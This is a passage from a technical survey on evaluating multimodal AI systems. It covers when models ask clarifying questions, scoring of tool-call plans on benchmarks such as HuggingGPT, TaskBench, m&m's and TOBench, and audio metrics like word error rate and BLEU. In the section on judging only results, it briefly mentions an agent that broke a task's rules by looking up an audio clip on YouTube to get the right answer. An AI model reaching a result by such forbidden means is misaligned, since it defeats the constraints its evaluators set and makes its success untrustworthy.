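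A system that notices a flaw in the input does not always ask about it. Qwen3-VL-235B usually stated an assumption and carried on, which it did for 37% of all inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often asked, which it did for 23% of all inputs. Both can be good responses, so a test of asking needs to count them separately.

### Why a test needs clear requests

Every request in *Hidden in Plain Sight* and every input in the main part of MMPCBench is flawed. A system that always asks a relevant question would therefore score perfectly on these tests, even if it also questioned every clear request. InternVL2.5 questioned 91% of the flawed requests in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, but without clear requests for comparison, we can't tell whether it recognised the flaws or just asks questions often.

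The VizWiz set used by Cao and colleagues contained only ambiguous questions, so it could not distinguish a system that always asks from one that decides perfectly when to ask. Both strategies led to 39.5% correct final answers with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On a mixture of clear and ambiguous questions, always asking led to 20.5% correct answers, while perfect decisions led to 41.8%.

A test with both kinds of request can report two error rates:

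$$M = \frac{\text{unclear requests on which the system did not ask}}{\text{all unclear requests}}, \qquad N = \frac{\text{clear requests on which the system asked}}{\text{all clear requests}}$$

$M$ is the fraction of ambiguous requests on which the system fails to ask a question, and $N$ is the fraction of clear requests on which it asks one. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) measures selectivity as the rate of asking on ambiguous requests minus the rate on clear ones, which equals $1 - M - N$. A system that always asks ($M = 0$, $N = 1$) and one that never asks ($M = 1$, $N = 0$) both score zero.

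The clear requests should resemble the unclear ones as closely as possible. Cao and colleagues create them by adding the missing detail to the same question. They also create versions with an irrelevant detail added, which are still unclear, so that a model can't succeed by treating every longer question as clear. For the dinner request, the missing detail could be "it's from all of us", which shows who the message is from, and an irrelevant detail could be "we had lasagne".

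In a side test, Li and colleagues gave seven models 639 pairs of inputs, each consisting of a valid input and a damaged version of it. Qwen3-VL-235B flagged 58.8% of the damaged inputs and 18.8% of the valid ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 39.6% of the damaged inputs and 1.56% of the valid ones. Qwen leads the main ranking, but it wrongly flagged valid inputs about twelve times as often as Claude.

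Attempts to make models ask more can have the same side effect. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) told three small vision models to ask about ambiguous questions or list the possible answers, and also adjusted the models' internal activations to encourage this. The models asked or listed answers on 86.4% of ambiguous questions but also on 66.3% of clear ones. When a separate classifier first judged whether the question was ambiguous, the rates were 73.6% and 17.0%. Adding the classifier nearly doubled $M$, from 13.6% to 26.4%, but lowered $N$ enough to make the system far more selective.

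### Training a model to ask

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models both to ask when a question is unclear and to answer when it is clear. They took clear questions about pictures, each with a known answer, and had GPT-4 make them ambiguous. For example, a question about what some umbrellas are made of became a question about what "them" is made of. GPT-4 also wrote a clarifying question for each ambiguous one.

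In the first stage of training, the model learned from sample dialogues mixed with clear questions that it should answer immediately. In the second, it learned from pairs of replies, one better than the other. The better reply was a clarifying question if the user's question was unclear, and an answer if it was clear.

The resulting model, Ask-LLaVA, was tested on equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions. The reported scores are precision $P$ (the share of the model's requests for clarification that were about ambiguous questions) and recall $R$ (the share of ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification). Because the two groups are the same size, these scores give both error rates. The model failed to ask on a share $M = 1 - R$ of the ambiguous questions and asked unnecessarily on a share $N = R(1-P)/P$ of the clear ones.

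| Model | Precision | Recall | Missed questions | Needless questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4V | 0.8776 | 0.3316 | 66.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7061 | 0.4447 | 55.5% | 18.5% |
| Ask-LLaVA-13B | 0.9389 | 0.5408 | 45.9% | 3.5% |

The trained model did better on both measures, although it still missed almost half of the ambiguous questions. Its accuracy score on ambiguous questions was also higher when it could ask (37.92) than when it had to answer immediately (31.61). On 400 ambiguous questions written by people, the gain was smaller, at 4.42 points.

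Labelling errors may inflate the missed-question rates. Riedler and colleagues had an annotator check 1,928 of the released questions about unclear references, and the annotator judged only 51.6% to be ambiguous and 32.8% to be clear. A model is right to answer a clear question mislabelled "ambiguous", but the test counts that answer as a missed question.

Volunteers also rated a sample of the clarifying questions on whether they fit the picture (faithfulness), reflected something the user might plausibly mean (reasonableness), and named something specific (clarity). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which falls sharply if any one is low.

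| Model | Faithfulness | Reasonableness | Clarity | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4V | 1.82 | 1.37 | 0.85 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o | 1.79 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| Ask-LLaVA-13B | 1.65 | 1.61 | 1.68 | 1.65 |

GPT-4V and GPT-4o stayed slightly closer to the picture but often asked vague questions that left the user to do the explaining. Ask-LLaVA usually proposed an interpretation for the user to confirm. The ranking is more useful than the scores, because GPT-4V's average for clarity was 0.85, which is below the questionnaire's minimum mark of 1. The test also favours Ask-LLaVA's style, because the simulated user can reply only "yes" or "no" and the questionnaire cites open-ended requests for detail as examples of poor clarity. A real user might be happy to answer an open-ended question such as "Who is the message from?"

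How often a system asks questions is a poor measure on its own, because a system can ask often and still fail. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions on simulated office work and succeeded in 3%. Claude asked far less often and succeeded in 11%, though other differences between the models may explain the gap.

### When a question is worth its cost

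Some requests are unclear in ways that hardly matter, and a good system should not ask about those. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that a system ask only when the expected improvement in the result exceeds the cost of the question to the user. If the user's answer would settle the matter, the rule reduces to

$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of misreading the request without asking, $L$ is the cost of a wrong result, and $c$ is the cost of the question.

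Suppose, using invented numbers, that answering a question about the grandmother's message takes the user 15 seconds of effort, and that the other burdens are also expressed in seconds.

| What is unclear | $p$ | $L$ | $p \times L$ | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who the message is from, if the user hears it before it goes out | 20% | 60 | 12 | Go ahead |
| Who the message is from, if the system sends it straight to the grandmother | 20% | 600 | 120 | Ask |
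| Whether the message should have two sentences or three | 50% | 10 | 5 | Go ahead |

The first two rows have the same ambiguity, but a mistake does ten times as much harm once the message has been sent. If the user speaks no Spanish, the first case becomes more like the second, because the user may not notice the mistake. The third detail is the most uncertain, but asking about it would waste the user's time. A rule based only on the system's confidence would favor asking about the third detail over the first two.

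The simple rule optimistically assumes that the user's answer to a clarifying question removes all risk. In *AQuA* (2026), two small models received one clarifying hint for each of 100 highly ambiguous questions about pictures, and one still got 20% wrong and the other 27%. If asking prevents only a share $r$ of the misreadings, the rule becomes $r \times p \times L > c$.

A system can also handle an unclear request without asking first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares asking first with acting and letting the user correct the result, as in the first row of the table. The system can also look for the missing detail itself. IntentLens, for example, searches the picture and the user's history because Chen and colleagues wanted to reduce the need for follow-up questions. Earlier messages to the grandmother might show how the user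 normally signs them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that such a search saves the user's attention for other tasks but takes the agent time.

The same reasoning can help a buyer choose between systems with different error rates. Again as an illustration, we can treat each flag as a question and count a missed question as four times as bad as a needless one. Based on the figures for the 639 pairs, Qwen3-VL-235B's errors would then do less total harm than Claude Sonnet 4.5's if more than about 18% of requests are flawed, and more if fewer are. A test with equal numbers of clear and unclear requests can measure both error rates, but the choice also depends on how often real users send unclear ones.

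## Scoring the plan of model calls

Once a system has understood a request, its orchestrator plans which tools to call, in what order, and what to pass from one to the next. A tester can score this plan without running the tools, so a poor captioner or speech synthesizer can't affect the score.

### A plan as a graph

Testers usually represent a plan as a graph. Each node is a call to a tool, and an edge leads from one call to another that uses its output. The correct plan for the dinner request is caption → write → translate → speak, which has four nodes and three edges. Suppose the system leaves out translation and produces the plan caption → write → speak.

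The most common scores compare the system's plan with a reference plan written in advance. If $V$ is the set of tools in the reference plan and $\hat{V}$ the set in the system's plan, then

$$P = \frac{|\hat{V} \cap V|}{|\hat{V}|}, \qquad R = \frac{|\hat{V} \cap V|}{|V|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of the tools in the system's plan that appear in the reference plan, and recall $R$ is the share of the reference tools that the system included. $F_1$ is their harmonic mean. *Node F1* is this score for tools, and *edge F1* is the same score for connections between tools. A connection counts as correct only if the tools at both ends match.

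*Argument-name F1* applies the same formula to the names of each call's inputs and settings, such as the text and target language for a translator. A stricter version also compares their values. *Normalised edit distance* is the number of steps that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the system's sequence into the reference sequence, divided by the length of the longer sequence, so lower is better. *Exact match* gives credit only if the whole plan matches the reference.

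To score the arguments, we assume that the captioner needs an image, the writing tool needs text, the translator needs text and a language, and the speech tool needs text and a voice. The system correctly picks a Spanish voice.

| Score | In the reference plan | In the system's plan | In both | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Node F1 | 4 tools | 3 tools | 3 | 0.86 |
| Edge F1 | 3 connections | 2 connections | 1 | 0.40 |
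| Argument-name F1 | 6 names | 4 names | 4 | 0.80 |
| Argument name-and-value F1 | 6 pairs | 4 pairs | 3 | 0.60 |
| Normalised edit distance | 4 steps | 3 steps | One step to insert | 0.25 |
| Exact match | | | | 0 |

By most of these scores, the plan is nearly right, yet the grandmother gets an English message in a Spanish accent. The scores measure how many calls differ from the reference, but not how much each difference matters. A plan with all four steps and a needless object detector would have a node F1 of 0.89, almost the same as the faulty plan's, but the grandmother would hear the correct message.

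Edge F1 is the most sensitive partial score here because leaving out one tool removes two correct connections and creates a wrong one, from the writing tool directly to the speech tool.

### HuggingGPT's record of each stage

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) described a system much like AudioGPT, with ChatGPT as the orchestrator and models from the Hugging Face website as its tools. Unlike the AudioGPT paper, it reported scores for planning. The orchestrator wrote its whole plan as a list of tasks before any tool ran. Each entry gave the task's name, its number, the numbers of the tasks it depended on, and its arguments, with placeholders for files that earlier tasks would produce.

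The researchers sorted requests by the shape of the plan and scored each shape differently. They looked only at the task names, not the arguments.

| Shape | Example | Main score | GPT-3.5's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single | Show a funny picture of a cat | Share with the right task | 52.62% |
| Sequential | Replace the cat in a picture with a dog | Normalised edit distance | 0.54 |
| Graph | Decide which of two pictures is more like a third | Share that GPT-4 judged correct | 50.48% |

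These results come from 3,497 requests whose reference plans GPT-4 wrote, so the first two scores measure agreement with GPT-4. In a side experiment, even GPT-4 scored at most 67.52% against those plans on the single-task requests.

Experts therefore wrote reference plans for another 46 requests, 24 sequential and 22 graph-shaped. GPT-4 got 41.36% of the sequential plans and 58.33% of the graph-shaped ones right, while GPT-3.5 got 18.18% and 20.83%. With so few requests, each plan changes a score by more than four points, but one or two plans can't explain the gap between the two models.

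In the most useful part of the evaluation, three experts followed 130 requests through the system. They judged whether each plan could run and whether it made sense for the request, applied the same two criteria to the models chosen to carry it out, and then judged whether the final result satisfied the user.

| Experts' verdict | Alpaca-13B | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan could run | 51.04% | 79.41% | 91.22% |
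| Plan made sense | 32.17% | 58.41% | 78.47% |
| Chosen models could run | | | 93.89% |
| Chosen models made sense | | | 84.29% |
| Request satisfied | 6.92% | 15.64% | 63.08% |

GPT-3.5 satisfied 63.08% of requests. That figure alone doesn't show a developer what to repair, but the judgments of the earlier stages narrow it down. At least 12% of GPT-3.5's plans could run but made no sense, as a plan would if it left out a needed translation. If bad plans and bad choices of model occurred independently, both the plan and the choice of models would have been sensible for about 66% of requests. That is close to the final 63.08%, so the orchestrator's decisions may account for most of the failures, in which case better captioning or speech models would have helped little.

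Vicuna, by contrast, made sensible plans for 58.41% of requests but satisfied only 15.64%, so at least 42% of requests failed despite a sensible plan. Improving its planning would not have addressed most of its failures.

These inferences rest on averages, which don't show which requests failed at which stage. A system can also sometimes satisfy a user despite an odd plan. A tester who repeats the study should keep the verdicts for each request, so that they can attribute each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong.

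### Larger tests with more detailed scores

HuggingGPT's labels were expensive or unreliable because someone had to work out a plan for each request. *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, starts with the plan and generates a request to match. It maps which tools can use the output of which others, samples a small piece of that map, and has GPT-4 write a request that needs exactly those tools. This produced 17,331 requests with reference plans, across three collections of tools: 23 AI tasks from Hugging Face, 40 multimedia tools such as video editors, and 40 everyday services such as shopping.

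The method doesn't guarantee a good match between request and plan. Three experts rated 50 samples on how well the plan fulfilled the request, and their average rating was 3.66 out of 5.

GPT-4 did best overall on all three collections. Its scores, in per cent, were:

| Tools | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Argument-name F1 | Argument name-and-value F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 81.54 | 54.70 | 77.31 | 60.86 |
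| Multimedia | 90.90 | 69.27 | 87.06 | 72.31 |
| Everyday services | 96.91 | 80.53 | 97.02 | 71.14 |

The gap between node and edge scores varies a good deal. It was 16 points for GPT-4 on everyday services and 36 for GPT-3.5 on the Hugging Face tools, but Shen and colleagues put it at about 20 points across all models. They conclude that relations between tools are harder to understand than the tools themselves.

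Part of the gap also arises because an edge is correct only if both of its tools are. If GPT-4 chose each Hugging Face tool correctly 81.54% of the time, independently of the others, it would get both ends of a connection right about 66% of the time. By this rough estimate, wrong tools would account for about 15 of the 27 points, and wrong connections between correct tools for the other 12. On everyday services, the same calculation explains only 3 of the 16 points, so the difficulty there does seem to lie in the order of the steps.

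TaskBench has no working tools, and its requests mention files that don't exist, so nobody can run its plans. *m&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024) supplies real files and 33 working tools. Three annotators checked 4,427 generated requests, and all three approved the plans for 1,565 of them. From those, the researchers chose a balanced set of 882, most of which need three tools.

GPT-4's score on this set depends heavily on what the plan has to get right.

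| Requirement | GPT-4's score |
| --- | --- |
| The plan runs without an error | 97.73% |
| Right tools with the right argument names (F1) | 89.81% |
| Right tools (node F1) | 88.46% |
| Right connections (edge F1) | 78.80% |
| Right tools in the right order | 70.63% |
| The same, with identical argument values | about 15% |

The last figure is misleadingly low because many arguments are free text, such as the description of a picture to generate, and two good descriptions rarely use the same words. When Ma and colleagues also accepted text that implied the reference text, GPT-4 scored between 40% and 44%. They advise caution with any score for argument values. For the dinner request, a tester could require an exact match for the language and test the wording of the message separately.

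In the same benchmark, GPT-4 wrote the right sequence of tools for 70.63% of requests when it planned everything at once and for 61.68% when it planned one step at a time. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 59.64% and 19.27%. Models that planned step by step often stopped after being told that the latest step had succeeded, even though the user's request was still unfinished. For example, an orchestrator might report that it was done after only captioning the photograph.

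### Scores on the same data in 2026

Researchers still use TaskBench to compare planning methods. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o write plans and trained a small graph-based model to find suspicious tools and connections, which GPT-4o could correct. *DiG-Plan* (Li and Zhang, 2026) used a diffusion language model to list the tools and a conventional model to add the connections. The diffusion model revises the whole list instead of writing it from left to right. *GRAFT* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to treat each tool as a single word in their vocabulary.

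All three report results for the 23 Hugging Face tools.

| Source | Planner | Node F1 | Connections | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 79.60 | 55.27 (F1) | 34.20 |
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-4o with the graph-based checker | 82.82 | 60.71 (F1) | 43.80 |
| Li and Zhang | Diffusion model and conventional model | 73.4 | 25.8 (recall) | |
| Gao and colleagues | Mistral-7B, trained on the benchmark | 89.99 | | 63.20 |

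This table isn't a sound basis for ranking the planners. Gao and colleagues kept only requests whose plans form a simple chain of several tools, while Li and Zhang used equal numbers of single-tool, chain and branching requests. Their edge recall also doesn't penalise wrong extra connections, whereas edge F1 does. The planners are GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and much smaller models, so these scores don't show how well current flagships plan.

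Training on the benchmark makes the scores even harder to compare. Mistral-7B matched 7.82% of the reference plans when Gao and colleagues only prompted it, and 63.20% after they trained it on 2,351 requests from the same collection. The model surely learned to plan better, but it may also have learned which of several acceptable plans the benchmark tends to use as the reference. Both would raise its exact-match score.

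Small scoring choices can also matter. When Li and Zhang tested a diffusion model alone, it had the highest edge recall in their comparison, 0.335, although its node F1 was only 0.128. This is probably because of how single-tool requests are scored. Their reference plans have no connections, so any plan without connections gets full marks, even if it names the wrong tool or none. These requests make up a third of the test, so a system that returned nothing would score 0.333.

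### When several plans are right

The main objection to all these scores is that a request can have several valid plans, while the benchmark contains only one. Li and Zhang list this among the difficulties of the task. The same orchestrator may choose different valid plans on different attempts. In the dinner request, a capable language model could write the message directly in Spanish, or the system could translate the caption and write from that.

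| Plan | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Edit distance | What the grandmother hears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caption, write in English, speak | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.25 | An English message |
| Caption, write in Spanish, speak | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.25 | A Spanish message |
| Caption, translate the caption, write in Spanish, speak | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | A Spanish message |

The faulty plan and the shortest good plan get identical scores because they use the same tools in the same order and differ only in an instruction to the writing tool. The other good plan has an edge F1 of zero, lower than the faulty plan's.

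It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Ma and colleagues looked for tools that could replace each tool in a reference plan, checked the replacements by hand, and accepted every plan built from them. In most settings, this changed between 1% and 5% of examples from wrong to correct. GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 70.63% to 72.44%.

That is reassuring for comparisons between models on m&m's, but the problem is probably worse elsewhere. The researchers swapped tools position by position, so their method would reject a plan that merges two steps or changes their order, as both Spanish plans do. Generated requests also tend to spell out their steps. One multimedia request quoted by Gao and colleagues is to extract the audio from a video, raise its pitch and then make a colourful spectrogram. Few other plans would satisfy that request, whereas many more would satisfy the user with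 the dinner photograph.

#### Checking that each connection is legal

An evaluator can score a plan without a reference plan by checking only whether each tool can accept the output of the tool before it. Any valid plan then passes, whichever sequence of tools it uses. Gao and colleagues measure this compatibility as the share of consecutive step pairs in the system's plan that the map of tools allows.

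Many bad plans are also legal. The plan that omits the translation step is legal because the writing tool produces text and the speech tool accepts text. An earlier method, GNN4Plan, picks each tool only from those that can legally follow the one before. In Gao and colleagues' tests, all its connections were legal, but its plans matched between 12% and 38% of the reference plans on the two TaskBench collections. The check is useless in TaskBench's collection of everyday services, because the map allows all 1,560 ordered pairs of its 40 tools.

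Hao and colleagues tested how much legality checks help. When GPT-4o had to correct its illegal connections, its exact-match score rose by 0.6 points on the Hugging Face tools and 2.0 on the multimedia tools. Their own checker raised it by 9.6 and 9.0 points. They had trained it on reference plans with steps deleted but the remaining tools still fitting together, so the training data included many faults like the forgotten translation. But because those plans came from the benchmark itself, the checker may also favor the routes they use over alternatives.

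#### Running the plan

Running the plan is a stricter check because it exposes missing files and badly formed arguments. It still finds only faults that cause an error. GPT-4's plans in m&m's ran without errors 97.73% of the time, but people who examined the results of 85 requests judged about 70% of them correct.

Error messages can widen this gap. When a rule-based checker gave Llama-2-70B feedback on its plans, the share that ran rose from 31.52% to 71.32%, while its node F1 fell slightly. The feedback helped the model write plans that ran but not choose the right tools, which a developer who tracked only the share of plans that ran would have missed.

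#### Judging whether the plan would work

A person or a model judge can read the plan and decide whether it would satisfy the request. Shen and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge for HuggingGPT's graph-shaped requests because these can have several valid plans, but they warned that its verdicts were not always correct.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to 4,209 cases with text, images and video. The judge is given a reference plan but does not count a different route as an error if it is feasible and respects the user's constraints. On 1,109 requests that call for a complete plan, the judge marked 74.5% of GPT-5's plans correct, compared with 71.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, 64.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19.5% for GPT-4o.

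The judge also identifies the faults in each plan, which node and edge scores can't do. It found that 2.9% of GPT-5's plans and 33.5% of GPT-4o's were incomplete, as a plan with a forgotten translation would be. GPT-5's most common fault was breaking an explicit constraint, at 16.4%. GPT-5 misunderstood the user's goal in only 0.3% of cases, so nearly all its faults on these requests came after it had understood what the user wanted.

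A longer list of tools made planning harder. When Sun and colleagues added between two and ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones, the share of correct complete plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4% for GPT-5 and from 77.2% to 69.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the models only had to choose the next few steps of a task already under way, GPT-5 lost 6.7 points and Gemini lost nothing. This result is compatible with the finding in m&m's that step-by-step planning does worse, because there a model had to build the whole plan from its own earlier steps and decide when to stop, whereas here it continued from a record that the testers supplied. Testers should therefore use the same number of tools and the same way of planning as the real system.

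There is some evidence that plans that score better lead to better results. Sun and colleagues had three models use this scheme to revise their plans for 400 tasks from two other benchmarks, and both the plans and their results improved.

#### Requiring only the essential steps

*DynSTEER* (2026) replaces the single reference plan with a set of milestones. A language model writes several candidate plans, and a program discards any that name unavailable tools, contain circular dependencies or pass data of the wrong type. A step becomes a milestone if it appears in more than half of the remaining plans. Systems can then reach the milestones by different routes.

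But a step can be common without being necessary. If three of five valid plans for the dinner request include a translator and two have the message written in Spanish, translation becomes a milestone, and a system that writes good Spanish directly will miss it. The tester can avoid this by requiring that the text sent to the speech tool be in Spanish, instead of requiring a particular tool. Both Spanish plans meet that condition, and the faulty plan does not.

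#### Judging only the result

The most permissive option is to ignore the plan and check only whether the finished task is right. Every valid plan then gets full credit, including plans nobody foresaw. But the tester doesn't learn why a system failed, and may reward a success reached in an unacceptable way, as with the agent that broke the rules by looking up an audio clip on YouTube and gave the correct distance.

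It is better to judge whether the system passed by its result, and to use the plan to find out what went wrong. A mismatch with the reference plan is therefore a reason to inspect the run rather than fail it. If the grandmother's message arrives in Spanish without a call to a translator, the tester can add that plan to the accepted ones. If it arrives in English, the missing translator call is the first thing to investigate.

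## Scoring each model's output and the finished task

Even a perfect plan fails if one tool does its step badly. In AudioGPT, Huang and colleagues class such faults under capability. They propose measuring each tool separately and list test data and standard metrics for 16 audio tasks.

### Measures for each kind of output

The main measures on that list use different scales, and for two of them lower is better.

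| Task | Measure | Scale | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognition | Word error rate | Per cent, sometimes over 100 | Lower |
| Speech translation | BLEU | 0 to 1, often multiplied by 100 | Higher |
| Removing noise from speech | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decibels | Higher |
| Generating sound from text | FID | 0 upwards | Lower |
| Generating sound from text | CLAP score | −1 to 1 | Higher |
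| Text-to-speech | Mean opinion score | 1 to 5 | Higher |

Word error rate measures how far a transcript differs from what the speaker said:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of added words, and $N$ the number of words the speaker said. The spoken dinner request has 15 words: "Turn this into a short message for my grandmother and read it out in Spanish." Suppose two recognisers transcribe it.

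| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn this into a short message from my grandmother and read it out in Spanish | "from" for "for" | 1/15 = 6.7% |
| Um turn this into short message for my grandma and read it out in Spanish | "um" added, "a" missing, "grandma" for "grandmother" | 3/15 = 20% |

The transcript with the lower error rate is the harmful one, because it changes who the message is from. Word error rate is still the standard measure for speech recognition, and a large difference on a large test set is meaningful. Someone testing a whole system should also count errors in the words that change the plan, such as names, numbers, negations and "for" or "from".

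BLEU compares a translation with a reference translation written by a person. It combines $p_1$ to $p_4$, the shares of the translation's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \times (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

The factor $B$ lowers the score of translations that are shorter than the reference. If the reference for "we miss you a lot" is "te echamos mucho de menos", the equally good "te extrañamos mucho" scores zero because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. But "no te echamos mucho de menos", which tells the grandmother that the family doesn't miss her much, has precisions of 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3 and scores 0.76. Some of these errors cancel out over a whole test set. Even so, translation researchers now generally prefer metrics trained on people's ratings, such as COMET, and report BLEU mainly for comparison with older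 work.

To measure the signal-to-noise ratio of cleaned speech, a tester adds noise to a clean recording, has the tool remove it, and compares the output with the original. The ratio is $10 \log_{10}(\text{signal power} / \text{error power})$, so at 20 decibels the speech has 100 times the power of the remaining error. This measure works well for tools that filter out noise, but less well for newer tools that regenerate the voice, because their output can sound clear without matching the original wave. It also requires a clean original, which isn't available for users' recordings. Huang and colleagues' list adds PESQ, which estimates how good the speech would sound to a listener, and STOI, which estimates how intelligible it would be.

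FID, the Fréchet inception distance, was designed for pictures and has variants for sound. A neural network turns every item into a list of numbers, and the tester compares the averages $\mu$ and the covariances $\Sigma$ of a real collection ($r$) and a generated one ($g$):

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

FID scores a whole collection of files, so it can't show whether any one file is good. It also doesn't measure whether the files match the requests. If a tester shuffled all the generated sounds so that each user received somebody else's, the FID would stay the same. Researchers still report it, but it is weak evidence that a system gives users what they asked for.

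CLAP, a model trained on sounds and their descriptions, can be used to score how well a generated sound matches the user's request. The score is the similarity between CLAP's representations of the request and the sound. It can help detect that a sound contains a dog when the user asked for birds, but it is less reliable for details such as which sound comes first. A generator trained with CLAP may also score well simply because of that training.

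The mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings from 1 to 5, is still the standard measure of how natural speech sounds. Ratings depend on who listens and what else they hear in the same session, so a 4.2 in one study isn't necessarily better than a 4.0 in another. A recording can also get a 5 for naturalness even if it says the wrong thing.

### Why good parts do not make a good whole

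If the captioner, writer, translator and speech tool each produce correct output 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four will be correct on the dinner request only about 81% of the time.

In practice, the result may well be worse, because the tools are tested separately on easier material than they receive in the system. Huang and colleagues' list tests speech recognition on LibriTTS, recordings of people reading audiobooks, and text-to-speech on LJSpeech, recordings of one woman reading English prose. Neither resembles a request spoken at a noisy dinner or a message in Spanish. In the system, each tool also receives the previous tool's output, including its mistakes. Some requirements also depend on several tools together. For example, a picture and a caption may both be excellent but overlap on the slide.

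Scores in different units, such as a 5% word error rate, 15 decibels and an opinion score of 4.2, can't be averaged into a meaningful overall score. Converting them all to a scale from 0 to 100 only hides the problem. Suppose system A has a word error rate of 5% and an opinion score of 3.8, which converts to 70, while system B has a word error rate of 10% and an opinion score of 4.2, which converts to 80.

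| Error rate that counts as zero points | A: recognition | B: recognition | A: average | B: average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 95 | 90 | 82.5 | 85 |
| 20% | 75 | 50 | 72.5 | 65 |

The tester's choice of scale determines which system wins. B wins if the scale runs to 100% errors, and A wins if the tester decides that a recogniser with 20% errors is already useless. In an average, a pleasant voice can also make up for a misheard request, though it can't for the grandmother.

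### TOBench and the rule that every check must pass

The alternative is to score the finished task. *TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this with 100 tasks, 67 from customer service and 33 from creative work. The tasks draw on 324 tools across 27 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, but the system gets only the tools relevant to each task. In one task, a hotel manager wants a picture of a young guest as an astronaut and a welcome slide for the television in the guest's room. The system also receives professional rules that the manager never mentions, such as how large the title should be and where the logo should go.

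A language model proposed the scenarios, and two doctoral students spent about a month collecting realistic cases and files. They discarded about two thirds of what they collected. The researchers also dropped tasks that depended on unreliable tools, so the scores probably understate how often such jobs go wrong in everyday use.

Each task has its own checking program, which people reviewed. Some checks are mechanical, such as whether a file has the right name. For others, a model judge looks at the rendered slide or picture. The rest concern the tools, for example whether a weather forecast in a document really came from a lookup. The system gets credit for a task only if it passes every check:

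$$S_i = \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} e_{i,j}$$

Here $e_{i,j}$ is 1 if the system passes check $j$ of task $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $m_i$ is the number of checks. Because a task counts as complete only if every check passes, a system with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent checks completes only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of its tasks. If failures tend to occur together, the figure is higher, up to 95% when all ten checks always pass or fail together.

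The best of the 18 models in the results, Qwen3.5-Plus, completed 41.0% of the tasks, and people completed 94.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were the best of the closed models, with 32.0% each. The published percentages work out to these numbers of completed tasks:

| Tasks | Qwen3.5-Plus | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer service, easy (29) | 19 | 13 | 14 |
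| Customer service, medium (28) | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Customer service, hard (10) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Creative work, easy (10) | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Creative work, medium (10) | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Creative work, hard (13) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All (100) | 41 | 32 | 32 |

With 100 tasks, chance can move a score of 41% by almost ten points either way, so Qwen3.5-Plus's lead over the other models is uncertain. Its successor, Qwen3.6-Plus, scored 32%. The gap between models and people is far too large for chance to explain. Spending more didn't reliably raise scores, since Qwen3.5-Plus cost $0.17 per task and scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $2.37.

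The all-must-pass rule makes the gap look larger than scoring each check separately would. If every task had ten independent checks, a system could reach 41% by passing about 91% of them, and people would reach 94% by passing 99.4%. The rule also magnifies the effect of faults in the checking programs. If each of ten checks wrongly failed good work 1% of the time, a perfect system would score only 90%. Since people's work passed 94% of the time, such errors can't account for much of the gap, unless the checks penalise acceptable methods that only the models use.

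#### Where the runs failed

Liu and colleagues sorted the failures by hand into five groups.

| Group | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong or missing tool call | The system never saves the finished file |
| Wrong settings for a tool | It asks for a page beyond the end of a document |
| Misread picture, sound or video | It miscounts the chairs on a floor plan |
| Missing or inadequate check of the result | It never looks at the slide it made |
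| Fault outside the agent's decisions | An external service is down |

Wrong calls and settings were the most widespread problem. Stronger models made fewer of these mistakes, and most of their remaining errors came from misreading media or stopping without a proper check.

Some of the misreadings were small. Gemini 3 Pro counted 28 chairs instead of 27 in a sketch of a wedding layout, which made its budget $5 too high and caused it to fail the task. Others were more serious. MiniMax-M2.5 examined a video of a food courier mostly at ten-second intervals, missed the moment when he threw the food, and reported no evidence of aggression. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a correct transcript of another video but took its screenshot from the wrong moment. The error was in matching the sound to the picture, so a test of its speech recogniser would not have caught it.

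Taking more steps didn't always improve the result. Qwen3.5-Plus used about 35 steps to adjust two signatures on a lease, but still left one over the printed labels and the other well away from its line.

### Partial credit and newer models

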